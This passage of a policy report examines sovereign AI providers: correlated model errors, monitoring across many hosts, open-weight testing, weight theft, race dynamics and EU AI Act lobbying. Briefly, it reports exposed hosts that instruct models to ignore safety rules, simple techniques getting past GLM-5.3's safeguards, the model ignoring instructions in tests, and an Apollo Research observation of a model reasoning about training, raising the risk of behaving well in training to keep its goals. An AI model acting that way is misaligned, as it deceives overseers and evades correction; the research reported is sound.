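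This dispute matters less to a hospital choosing a backup than to a government deciding whether to pay for another model. If two models fail on the same patients, the backup doesn't help those patients, whether the cause is similar training or difficult cases. The cause matters to the government because a differently trained model might correct errors that come from similar training, but would probably still fail on the difficult cases.

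Copies of one model provide very little independent judgement. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that ten AI forecasters running on the same model were worth about 1.4 independent ones. If ρ is the average correlation between the errors of n forecasters, their effective number is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With the paper's correlation of about 0.68, thirty forecasters would be equivalent to only about 1.45 independent ones. So thirty hosts of one open-weight model offer hardly more protection against a wrong answer than one or two would, though they can keep a service running when some of them fail.

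Different companies' models can also make closely correlated errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. These are higher than the 0.68 for copies of one model, though the two papers used different questions and measured errors differently. Some of this correlation is probably unavoidable, because every forecaster will get a surprising event wrong.

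### Do several models together make fewer errors?

Backups can still be worth having if they share faults, as even separately written programs can. In a 1986 experiment, 27 programmers separately wrote the same missile-launch program, and their programs failed on the same test cases far more often than chance would predict. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They ran each of the 48 programs that passed an initial screening on a million test cases. Two or more programs failed together on 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if the failures were independent.

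The programs nevertheless did better in groups. A single program failed on 387 cases on average. When three programs decided by majority vote, the average fell to 131, and 68 percent of the possible groups of three had no failures. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) similarly reports that groups of three programs achieved 43 percent of the improvement that independent failures would bring, compared with less than 30 percent for groups of programs from a single model.

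Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the instructions. This suggests that changing suppliers would not remove this source of shared failure. If a health ministry issues an unclear rule about dosages, thirty different models may misread it in the same way.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote among fifteen models was less accurate than the best single model, at 84.3 percent against 90.5 percent. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. Ron and colleagues compared their groups with the average program, while the Colombian test compared its group with the best model, so the two results conflict less than they seem to. A vote may help a ministry that doesn't know which model is best, but if it does know, it may do better using that model alone.

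For 98.4 percent of the Colombian questions, at least one of the fifteen models had the right answer. A court or ministry could therefore use several models and send the cases where they disagree to a person, instead of letting the majority decide. It would still miss the cases where all the models made the same mistake.

It may also be possible to choose models that are less alike. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared 38 models by compressing pairs of their responses together as computer files, because responses with similar patterns compress better together. The comparison allowed for length and the mix of characters. Pairs of models that were further apart on this measure shared somewhat fewer wrong answers on other tests. When Tieman and Markou used the measure to choose groups of five models, majority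 votes gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than in other groups of similar ability. The gain is modest, but the method needs only the models' responses, so a supervisor could use it on closed models too.

### When is diversity real?

Whether two providers are independent depends on the kind of failure. Suppose a European hospital wants a backup for the closed American model it uses, which runs on Amazon's cloud.

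| Backup | After an American order against the main model | During an Amazon outage | When the main model gives a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A local reseller of the same model | Stops | May work, if nothing it needs runs on Amazon | Usually gives the same answer |
| Another American company's model | Works, unless the order covers it too | Works only if it avoids Amazon | Often gives the same answer |
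| A Chinese open-weight model on a domestic host | Works | Works, if the host avoids Amazon | Often gives the same answer |
| A domestic model trained from scratch, on a domestic host | Works | Works, if the host avoids Amazon | May give a different answer, but is probably less accurate overall |

The two backups on domestic hosts give the best protection against foreign orders and cloud failures. A country needs only a few such providers to get most of this protection. Thirty resellers of one American model would give it none against an American order. New chips and updated models could still be hard to get in a long dispute, but machines already in the country would keep working.

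Protecting against wrong answers by adding providers is harder. A national model may make different mistakes partly because it makes more of them, so a hospital would have to test the model on its own cases before relying on it. Greenberg Traurig similarly advises companies that a replacement for a suspended model may need new checks on data handling and accuracy before anyone uses it.

The backup also has to be ready. If half the hospitals in a country turn to one small host at once, it may not have enough chips to serve them. Staff need to have practised the switch, and somebody has to pay for computers that stand idle most of the year. The CMA found that cloud customers rarely switch supplier, so the market is unlikely to provide this kind of backup by itself.

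A tested backup would also make a domestic supervisor more powerful. The supervisor could order the main model to stop without taking AI away from every hospital, so ministers would find the order much easier to defend. But if the dangerous model runs on the domestic host, the US government can't stop it by ordering a company in California to shut it down. The domestic supervisor has to know the model is there and be willing to act.

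## What happens to monitoring when models run on many separate hosts?

A supervisor can know that a dangerous model is running on a domestic host but not know what people are doing with it, because only the host sees the requests. If thirty companies run the same open-weight model, each has its own customers' records and nobody has them all.

### What a central provider can see and do

A company that runs its own model can usually see where customers connect from, how they pay and what they ask. It can compare accounts, notice when several are being used for the same project, and ban them. It can also add a filter for every user at once, as Anthropic did before it restored Fable 5.

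OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (8 October 2026) describes two influence campaigns that used ChatGPT until the company banned their accounts. One was Russian and ran a fake research centre in Latin America. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the centre's local staff apparently did not know who they were working for and did much of its research themselves. The operators used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents and write scripts for audio recordings, and some of their false claims spread far enough to draw official denials.

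But the Russians mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, not to make fakes, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). In one report, they said they had impersonated an education authority in Peru and gotten schools to hold events featuring Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis. A Peruvian outlet confirmed one such event, and a Polish member of the European Parliament reacted to news of it. Someone searching the internet for AI-generated text would probably have missed this. OpenAI could connect the event to the campaign because it had the operators' report.

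OpenAI has learned about other operations in the same way. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) describes a user with links to Chinese law enforcement. ChatGPT refused to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, but the user also asked it to edit status reports on a much wider set of covert operations. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts whose work reports revealed how their operators thought about security.

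### What monitoring misses

OpenAI doesn't allow access from Russia, so the Russian operators hid their location with VPNs. The Iranian operators did the same. They invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles under those names in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost 2 million followers on Facebook. The first article that OpenAI found appeared in July 2025 and the last in October 2026, the month OpenAI announced the bans. The campaign kept publishing for about fifteen months, though the operators may not have used ChatGPT for all of it. OpenAI thought a company might be running the campaign for a client but could not identify the company.

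The logs can also mislead investigators. Some of the Russian operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with, presumably to impress their superiors, and OpenAI had to check their claims against outside evidence.

A developer also sees only what people do with its own model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a campaign, probably Russian, that returned after an earlier ban and used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) warns that operators may use different models for different stages of their work. So even in today's concentrated market, the evidence is split between several companies.

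These reports cover only the campaigns OpenAI found, so they can't be used to work out what share of misuse it catches. OpenAI also decides what to publish and when. A supervisor in Peru has no evident right to see the logs about Peruvian schools.

### How splitting the records hides a pattern

Suppose a campaign sends 200 requests to an AI model, and an automatic filter has a 2 percent chance of flagging each one. One flag could be a mistake, but an investigator who sees three will recognise the campaign. If all 200 requests go to one provider, the chance of at least three flags is about 76 percent.

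If the campaign spreads its requests evenly over several hosts with filters just as good as before, at least one host still has to collect three flags by itself. The chance of that falls to 54 percent with two hosts, 21 percent with five, and less than 2 percent with twenty, because each investigator sees only part of the campaign.

The hosts could restore the 76 percent by pooling their flags, but that would mean sharing information about customers, some of whom chose a local host so that their data would stay with it. Pooling would not help if the operators sent everything to the one host with no filter, or ran the model themselves.

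Accidental faults can be hard to spot for the same reason. If a model occasionally suggests the wrong drug dose, a provider serving a hundred hospitals may receive several complaints in a week and look for a common cause. A host serving three hospitals may receive one complaint in a year and attribute it to chance.

### The scan of exposed hosts

People who run a model on their own computer may not appear in any AI company's records. Two security research groups, SentinelLABS and Censys, could count some of these users because their machines were open to the internet. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* describes 293 days of scanning for computers that run Ollama, a free program for using open-weight models. Ollama normally accepts requests only from the machine it runs on, but an owner can open it to everyone by changing one setting.

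The scan found 175,108 such hosts in 130 countries and recorded 7.23 million observations of them. Thirty-six percent of the hosts appeared only once, and together they made up less than 1 percent of the observations. The 13 percent that appeared more than 100 times, about 23,000 machines, produced nearly 76 percent of the observations. A supervisor or security team with limited time would do best to start with those machines.

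Over 48 percent of the hosts advertised "tool calling", meaning the model can operate other software as well as write text. It might be able to run code or read files, depending on what the owner has connected. SentinelLABS considered tool calling on a host without a login the most serious risk, because a stranger could get the model to act on the owner's systems. Strangers could also use the machines for spam or phishing at the owners' expense, with no provider watching for abuse. At least 201 hosts gave the model standard instructions to ignore its safety rules. The true number is probably higher, since the scan could detect only instructions that the hosts revealed.

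It is less clear where the machines were. In one classification, 56 percent were on telecoms networks, including home broadband. In a broader grouping, 32 percent were on telecoms and home networks and another 32 percent were on hyperscalers' clouds. Their location matters for oversight because Amazon or Microsoft can switch off a customer's server, while a broadband company may be neither able nor willing to deal with a model on a home computer.

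One method also failed to classify 16 percent of the hosts, and the other failed on 19 percent. A failed classification means that the researchers could not tell what kind of network a host was on, but some of those owners might be easy to find by other means. The figures therefore don't quite support SentinelLABS's description of nearly a fifth of the infrastructure as anonymous. Even for classified hosts, knowing that an address belongs to a telecoms company doesn't reveal which customer has the machine.

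### "Governance inversion"

The owners were spread over more than 4,000 networks, but they had mostly chosen the same models. Meta's Llama was the most common, followed by Alibaba's Qwen2 and Google's Gemma2, whether measured by observations, hosts or days of activity. The owners had also compressed their models in similar ways, with one format appearing on 48 percent of hosts. A flaw in how models in that format process text could therefore affect a large share of hosts at once.

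SentinelLABS calls this combination a "governance inversion". Responsibility for how people use the models is spread over thousands of homes and server rooms, while everyone depends on a few developers for the models. According to SentinelLABS, traditional rules are based on the opposite assumption, that a few companies run the services and rely on a wide range of suppliers.

The few developers at the top are a natural place for a supervisor to intervene, but only until they publish a model's weights. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Zhipu AI, which uses the name Z.ai outside China, held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks in August 2026 because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. The company used the time to test and strengthen the safeguards.

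The delay does not seem to have achieved much. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) found that simple techniques got past the published model's safeguards in most of its simulated tests. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai. Users who run the model themselves could have got around stronger safeguards too. CAISI, the US government's testing body, made the same point about the previous model in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026).

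*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under an MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change or sell it. Z.ai can later release a safer version but can't make anyone install it, and hosts may not have to tell the company they are running the model.

### What the scan can and cannot show about sovereign providers

The scan looked for one program and found 175,108 machines whose owners had left it open, so these machines are not a sample of sovereign AI providers. The scan would normally have missed a company that sells AI to hospitals, because such a company would require a login. It would also have missed a properly protected server run by a ministry or a criminal.

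Most of the exposed hosts also ran small models. The most common size, on 26 percent of hosts, was 8 to 14 billion parameters, and the next most common sizes were smaller. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on powerful data centre chips, which few of these owners are likely to have. The scan is therefore good evidence that people lose track of who is running open-weight models, but weak evidence that many unmonitored machines could carry out a serious cyberattack.

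Open-weight models, which people can download, are improving quickly, though. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) estimated in July 2026 that the best open-weight model was 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones on hacking tasks. The gap had been 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. A national provider with a proper data centre can run the best open-weight models, so its monitoring matters more than that of most machines in the scan.

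### Where registered sovereign providers fit

A sovereign provider that hosts an open-weight model falls between OpenAI and an exposed home computer in how easily it can be monitored. It has customer accounts and could keep logs, and its supervisor knows where to find it.

| | Closed model run by its developer | Open-weight model at a registered host | Open-weight model on a private machine |
|---|---|---|---|
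| Who can watch how people use it | The developer, for all customers | The host, for its own customers | The owner |
| Who can ban a user | The developer | The host, but the user may go to another one | The owner |
| Who can add a filter | The developer, for everyone at once | Each host separately | The owner |
| How a domestic supervisor gets the records | From the developer, which may be abroad | By ordering the host to produce them, if it kept any | By finding the machine first |

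A host may not use these powers. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* points out that organisations running GLM-5.2 have to arrange their own access controls, logging, monitoring and enforcement. There is little public evidence of whether, or how well, regional providers do this. OpenAI's threat reports give outsiders some basis for judging the company, but similar reports from sovereign providers are hard to find. Those providers may have little misuse to report, may deal with it privately, or may not be looking for it.

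Small hosts may monitor less than large ones. OpenAI has investigators who follow Russian and Iranian campaigns over several years. A company with fifty employees probably has none, and it has reasons not to keep logs unless the law requires them, because storing them costs money and gives hackers something to steal. Privacy is also a large part of what sovereign providers sell. A ministry that buys a cloud with no outside connections wants to be sure that nobody else, including the supplier, can read its requests. If only the customer holds the keys to its stored data, the host may be unable to read old logs even when a supervisor asks for them.

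Many sovereign providers may have less misuse to find. A host with twelve hospitals as its only customers knows who they are and can call them. Its main job is to notice when a doctor's login has been stolen or the model is giving bad advice, rather than to find a foreign influence campaign among millions of anonymous accounts. The risk is much higher at a host that sells a capable model to anyone with a credit card, so supervisors should probably ask such a host about its logging and banning practices first.

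A local host could also notice things that a distant one would miss. Staff in Lima would be more likely than staff in San Francisco to recognize that a message to schools isn't written the way an education authority would write it. When a Peruvian host finds something, a Peruvian supervisor can demand the records at once, without waiting for an American company to publish a report.

### What outsiders can learn from open weights

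Testing is the task of oversight that open weights help with most, since evaluators don't need the developer's permission.

CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from the model-sharing site Hugging Face and ran it on its own cloud servers. It finished the assessment on 8 July 2026, three weeks after the model's release. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but it refused none of the ten tasks that involved building working attacks on known software flaws. CAISI also tested the model on mathematics and science questions and got the same scores as Z.ai had published, which gave it some assurance that its setup was working properly.

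The British and American testers examined Kimi K3 before its developer had published the weights, so the way the model was hosted limited which tests they could run (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). They had to estimate its overall hacking ability from a single benchmark, which made the estimate less certain than for other models.

Having several testers also helps correct mistakes. *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*, an article on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026), describes how Japan's AI Safety Institute came close to badly underestimating GLM-5.3. The institute gave the model 41 known flaws in a component of the Chrome browser and asked it to write code that exploits them. GLM-5.3 averaged 0.61 points out of 16, well below the 2.80 of its predecessor, GLM-5.2.

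The testers then found in the logs that GLM-5.3 had never submitted any code for marking in 32 of the 41 tasks. They changed three settings that affected how their software handled the model's reasoning, and ran the test again. This time GLM-5.3 scored 8.34, compared with 3.37 for GLM-5.2 and 5.22 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. GLM-5.3 reached the most dangerous level of attack on eight tasks, while GLM-5.2 never reached it. Z.ai had published a similar score for GLM-5.3, about 8.70. CAISI's score was about 9.8, but CAISI had given the model three attempts at each task.

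If the institute had been the only organisation able to test GLM-5.3 and had stopped after the first attempt, supervisors might have believed that the new model was less dangerous than the old one. The corrected test took about 74 hours to run and cost an estimated $679 in usage fees, not counting staff time. Most governments could afford that. The test was still limited, because the component ran by itself, without a real browser's other protections, and the model may have read about some of the flaws during training.

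Private organisations tested the same model. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage cyberattacks at least once in tests by the security firm Irregular. This was the best result Irregular had seen from an openly available model. In separate tests, the model repeatedly ignored instructions.

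Højmark and Newman of Apollo Research were reading transcripts from standard tests when they happened to notice that GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned about its own training (*GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, 2026). It considered, for example, that a bad action might be reinforced and become more likely in future models. In their examples, GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals that it thought its developer wanted. But a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well during training, keep its goals, and act on them later.

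They could publish this without negotiating redactions with Z.ai. But Apollo Research could not learn everything it wanted from the open weights. Højmark and Newman suspect that the behaviour developed as the model learned to seek high scores in training, and they argue that evaluators need to study it during training. The published weights show only the end result, so an outsider would need Z.ai's cooperation to check their explanation.

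CAISI also warned that GLM-5.2 might give different results on Z.ai's own service or another company's, especially in tests of safeguards. And attackers can download the same file as the testers and try things the testers didn't think of. Japan's institute therefore cautions that a test that finds no sign of an ability does not prove the model lacks it.

All these benefits come from publishing the weights, and the number of hosts in the country would not change them. A national provider that keeps its own model closed adds nothing to them. A sovereign provider can, however, contribute computers that can run large models and staff who know how to run them, which a small country's supervisor might otherwise lack.

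### Closed models in more places

Hosts of open-weight models don't need to protect the weights from theft, because anyone can download them. Security becomes a serious problem when the developer of a closed model agrees to run it in many countries. Running the model in a German data centre, for example, requires putting its weights on machines there, even if the German customer never gets access to the file.

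If each data centre had a 1 percent chance each year of having a model's weights stolen, and the risks were independent, a model hosted in thirty data centres would have a 26 percent chance of theft each year. The real risks are unlikely to be independent, since thirty sites run by Microsoft could share a flaw in its software. Thirty local operators would be less likely to share a flaw, but some of them would probably have weak defences.

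Supervisors would be worse off if a model's weights were stolen than if they were published. In either case, whoever had the weights could run the model without the developer's filters, logs or bans. But after a theft, independent evaluators and defenders would have no copy to study, and the developer might not learn of the theft for months.

The developer also has to trust the operator and the government with authority over it. A state that can order a local company to produce records might also order it to copy the weights. Having the developer's own staff run the site reduces that danger, but the buyer then remains dependent on the developer, which it was trying to avoid. The developer has even less protection if the site is disconnected, because it can't watch for misuse or for signs that someone is copying the weights.

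Better hardware may ease this conflict. Confidential computing, for instance, can keep a model's weights encrypted everywhere except inside the chip, so an operator can run the model without being able to read them. Until developers trust this protection, they may send their newest models only to a few well-defended sites and offer older ones elsewhere. A country that insisted on a fully independent site might get an older model, which would be less dangerous if stolen but also less useful to its hospitals.

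## Do more competing developers and states push safety standards down?

The number of AI providers may affect how careful each one is, as well as how hard they are to supervise. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that a developer that delays a model for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious competitor. With thirty competitors instead of three, at least one is more likely to skip the tests.

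### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models when this pressure becomes dangerous. In the model, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works properly with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

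A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a competitor's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than letting a competitor win, so its expected gain is εse/μ. The cost is the added risk of disaster if it does win, and since each team wins one time in n, that comes to ε/n. Teams keep cutting safety until the gain no longer exceeds the cost, which happens at

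s = μ / (en)

or at total safety if μ is at least en. Extra teams lower s because each team becomes less likely to win. Its own carelessness is then less likely to cause the disaster, while the gain from cutting corners stays the same.

Armstrong and colleagues also looked at teams that know only their own capability and teams that know everyone's. With e at 0.5, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

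| What the teams know | Two teams, μ = 1 | Five teams, μ = 1 | Two teams, μ = 5 | Five teams, μ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 56% | 72% | 3% | 1.3% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

When μ is 1, a team can make up for a lack of skill by taking risks, and going from two teams to five always increases the danger. When μ is 5, skill matters much more. If each team then knows only its own capability, adding teams makes the race safer, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, they all choose total safety and the number of teams makes no difference. Armstrong and colleagues write that extra teams always increase the danger when capabilities are unknown, but their formula gives zero danger for both two and five teams.

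The race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If every team's capability is public, the leading team sets its safety at Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead over the second team, so it takes hardly any precautions when the race is close.

A supervisor that published every developer's progress might therefore make a close race worse. But *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) found that information can raise or lower the risk in races between states, since a state may also learn that its rivals are far behind and relax. Information also helps competitors keep to a slower pace. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), which models two firms that can slow down or pause at any time, the firms find it harder to sustain restraint when capabilities are hidden. A supervisor probably needs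 to know how far each developer has got, but it should think carefully before telling the others.

### How much does each extra developer add?

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents a newer model in which firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, more of the total goes to speed. Above a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect the result to do them more harm than good. UChicago Harris (2026) explains that a disaster would hurt a firm whether or not it had joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

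*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a similar race using illustrative numbers. Each laboratory decides how much of its computing power to spend on making models more capable, and 5 percent always goes to safety.

| Laboratories | Computing power spent on capability | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 11% | 53% |
| Three | 50% | 75% |
| Four | 95% | 81% |
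| Five | 95% | 81% |

The fifth laboratory changes nothing because the other four are already going as fast as they can. Gan took the 75 percent from another group's scenario and assumed the 50 percent, so these figures are not forecasts. Gan also assumes that an extra laboratory adds no danger of its own if all laboratories keep the same pace. If each one adds a fixed amount of danger, individual laboratories may slow down as others join, but the total risk still rises in Gan's examples.

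These models give a government good reason to hesitate before paying for another frontier developer, but they apply less to a company that adapts somebody else's AI model for hospitals.

### Are sovereign providers in the race?

Most sovereign providers aren't trying to build the most capable model in the world. In the version of Armstrong and colleagues' model where everyone's capability is public, only the top two teams affect the outcome. Extra teams increase the danger because all teams have the same chance of coming first, so adding more narrows the average gap between the top two. With n teams, that gap is μ/(n + 1), which is a third of μ with two teams and a sixth with five. Adding thirty companies that had no chance of reaching second place wouldn't change the gap.

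A provider can be fairly close to the frontier without racing, though, if it hosts the best open-weight model. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the delay by finding when a closed model first reached the open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

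Other measurements give a wider gap. Epoch AI put the average at four months for the first part of 2026, and its *Open-weight models* lists an October estimate of six to seven months for hacking skills. *How far behind are open models?* reports four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers may have tuned their open-weight models to the public tests. Raschka also counts only released models, and a closed developer may have reached the same level well before release.

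So a national host can offer models about as capable as the frontier was three to ten months ago. The developers of these models are mostly Chinese and American, and Moonshot, at least, is close enough to the leaders that it may put some pressure on them. The host itself adds little to that pressure.

National developers that train their own models could face more pressure to lower safety standards if their governments expect them to catch up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that people who were behind in a simplified race were more likely to choose unsafe development. Participants also responded to their opponent's previous move. Players in a game have much less to lose than a real company, but a minister who has promised voters a national rival to ChatGPT might put similar pressure on a developer.

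Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that a cautious government AI project can make private competitors more careful in some circumstances. UChicago Harris mentions Switzerland as a country trying something similar, but the Swiss model, Apertus, is probably too far behind the frontier to have this effect today.

### The unilateralist's curse

A company can release something dangerous because it misjudges the danger, even if it isn't in a race and doesn't want to cut corners. In 1859 many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia. Thomas Austin thought a few would do little harm and imported some, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

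*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses this story to illustrate a general problem. If any member of a group can take an action alone, the most optimistic member decides whether it happens. The larger the group, the more likely somebody is to have badly overestimated the benefits, even if everyone means well and the group's average judgement is sound. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) applies the idea to AI developers, who are likely to disagree about what is safe even when they are trying to act responsibly.

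If each of N providers has a probability p of releasing something it should not, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one does is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

With p at 1 percent, that comes to 4.9 percent for five providers and 39.5 percent for fifty.

The second figure is probably too high for a typical sovereign AI market, because providers that rely on the same safety tests don't decide independently. If half of each provider's 1 percent risk comes from a danger that a shared test fails to detect, the chance of at least one bad release among the fifty falls to about 23 percent. But when the shared test fails, all fifty may release something dangerous at once.

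The providers also differ in what they can release. If only four of the fifty can train a model capable of serious harm, and those four each have a 1 percent chance of a dangerous release while the other 46 each have a 0.01 percent chance, the chance of at least one dangerous release is 4.4 percent. A host that installs Kimi K3.1 Pro can misuse it or remove its safeguards, but Moonshot has already released the weights. But small companies may be less careful than large ones. If all fifty could do serious harm and each had a 3 percent chance of a dangerous release, the chance of at least one would be 78 percent.

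The most important factor is how many organisations can irreversibly release a dangerous new model. A government adds one to that number if it funds a frontier developer and wants it to publish its weights, but not if it funds a company that only hosts models.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest members of such a group should vote, defer to an institution, or at least demand stronger evidence before acting alone. In one of their examples, which has four members, each should act only if the apparent benefit is at least one standard deviation above zero. A national developer might similarly treat it as a warning if more experienced companies have held back a comparable model.

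*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their advice, since much progress has come from people who ignored the majority, though they add that people may remember the successes better than the failures. Even if acting alone has usually turned out well, publishing a dangerous model's weights is unusually risky because the developer can't take them back.

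### More people looking for flaws

A larger group helps when somebody needs to speak up. If p in the same formula is instead the chance that each organisation finds and reports a flaw in a widely used model, then P is the chance that at least one does. With p at 10 percent, P is 41 percent for five organisations and 99.5 percent for fifty. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War although most of his colleagues with access presumably thought he shouldn't.

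It is again generous to assume that hosts find problems independently, because fifty hosts that run the same standard test will all miss any problem that test can't detect. A company with no safety staff may have almost no chance of finding anything.

Hosts of open-weight models can examine a model closely but can't cause a new release of its weights, so adding hosts increases the number of parties who could report a flaw more than the number who could cause a harmful release. A government could get much of the same benefit by paying for another testing body instead of another provider. Whoever finds a flaw also has to report it carefully, because publishing details of the attack before anyone can fix the flaw may be the kind of unilateral mistake that Bostrom and colleagues describe.

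### When states compete

National law can stop a single company from making a reckless decision, but the same problem may remain among countries. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the country with the most favourable view of an activity is the most likely to allow it.

Companies can engage in regulatory arbitrage, which means moving an activity to the jurisdiction with the weakest rules. A developer might train and test its models in a country that doesn't scrutinize this work, then sell access over the internet to customers elsewhere. Other countries may then loosen their rules to keep their companies from leaving. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that governments may be less willing to accept safety measures that slow their own developers if they think other countries aren't adopting similar ones.

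A country can limit regulatory arbitrage by applying its rules to every company that sells there, including foreign ones. Sovereign providers also have less freedom to move than most companies. Customers choose them because they are under domestic control, and the largest customer is often the government. A French company that moved abroad to avoid French rules would lose much of its appeal to French ministries.

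Such a company has more to gain by getting the rules changed at home, and its government may be sympathetic, since the same government may fund it, buy from it and supervise it. If the supervisor finds the company's model unsafe, that embarrasses the minister who chose the company, reduces the value of a public investment and may interrupt a public service. Even an honest supervisor may therefore be somewhat reluctant to reach that finding.

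Politicians who promise to support companies also tend to promise them lighter rules. Frazier writes that at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, President Macron courted investors with pledges to "simplify" EU regulations while French officials promoted Mistral. DW reports that Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, promised a lean system of AI oversight "clearly focused on the needs of the economy". He also promised safe AI, and a small supervisor can still do its job well. But a supervisor told to focus on the economy's needs might find it awkward to shut down a leading German company's product.

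The US Atomic Energy Commission had this problem. It both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress gave the two jobs to separate agencies in the 1970s. A government with a national AI company could also separate promotion from regulation. As a customer, it could, for example, refuse to sign a contract until the company hands over its test records.

### The fight over the EU's AI Act

In 2023, the EU institutions negotiating the AI Act had not yet settled how to treat foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other companies build products. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) describes the approach under discussion as graduated, with stricter requirements for more powerful models.

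Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) reports that in November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed any statutory regulation of foundation models in a joint paper and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Developers would publish technical information about their models, the results of bias studies and the models' intended uses, according to Agence Europe. There would be no penalties at first. The three governments wanted the law to focus on how people use AI rather than on the models themselves.

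Two of the governments had national companies to protect, and Verfassungsblog (2023) attributes the change of position to pressure from those companies, France's Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), which campaigns against corporate lobbying, describes documents in which Aleph Alpha argued for regulating only the applications of models. Aleph Alpha's founder, Jonas Andrulis, met the entire German government at a cabinet retreat in August 2023. In October, after a meeting with the technology industry, the economy minister, Robert Habeck, called for "innovation-friendly regulation" that would include general-purpose AI. The timing fits the lobbying explanation, but German ministers may also have believed that strict rules would hurt Europe's chances of catching up.

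Mistral was also less independent of American companies than its supporters might have assumed. *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act* (Bertuzzi, 2024) reports that Mistral was negotiating a partnership with Microsoft while it lobbied for looser rules. Aleph Alpha now belongs to a Canadian company. Governments that weaken a rule to protect a national company can't be sure that it will stay independent of foreign companies.

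The three governments did not get the exemption for foundation models that they had asked for. The European Commission offered a compromise that kept the graduated approach but weakened the rules, and AI experts wrote to the German government to protest against dropping foundation models from the law. The European Parliament approved the final Act in March 2024. BABL AI's *France, Germany, and Italy Reach Agreement on AI Regulation* notes that the EU's AI Office and national authorities now oversee enforceable rules with penalties, so codes of conduct did not replace the law. Corpwatchers nevertheless argues that the two start-ups and the large technology companies succeeded in undermining the Act. They may have weakened its rules.

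France, Germany and Italy are three of the EU's largest members, but they still had to negotiate with the Parliament and the other governments. A country making its own law might not have faced anyone who could refuse. This is a reason to worry more about national companies where one government writes the rules alone.

### Can companies compete to be safer?

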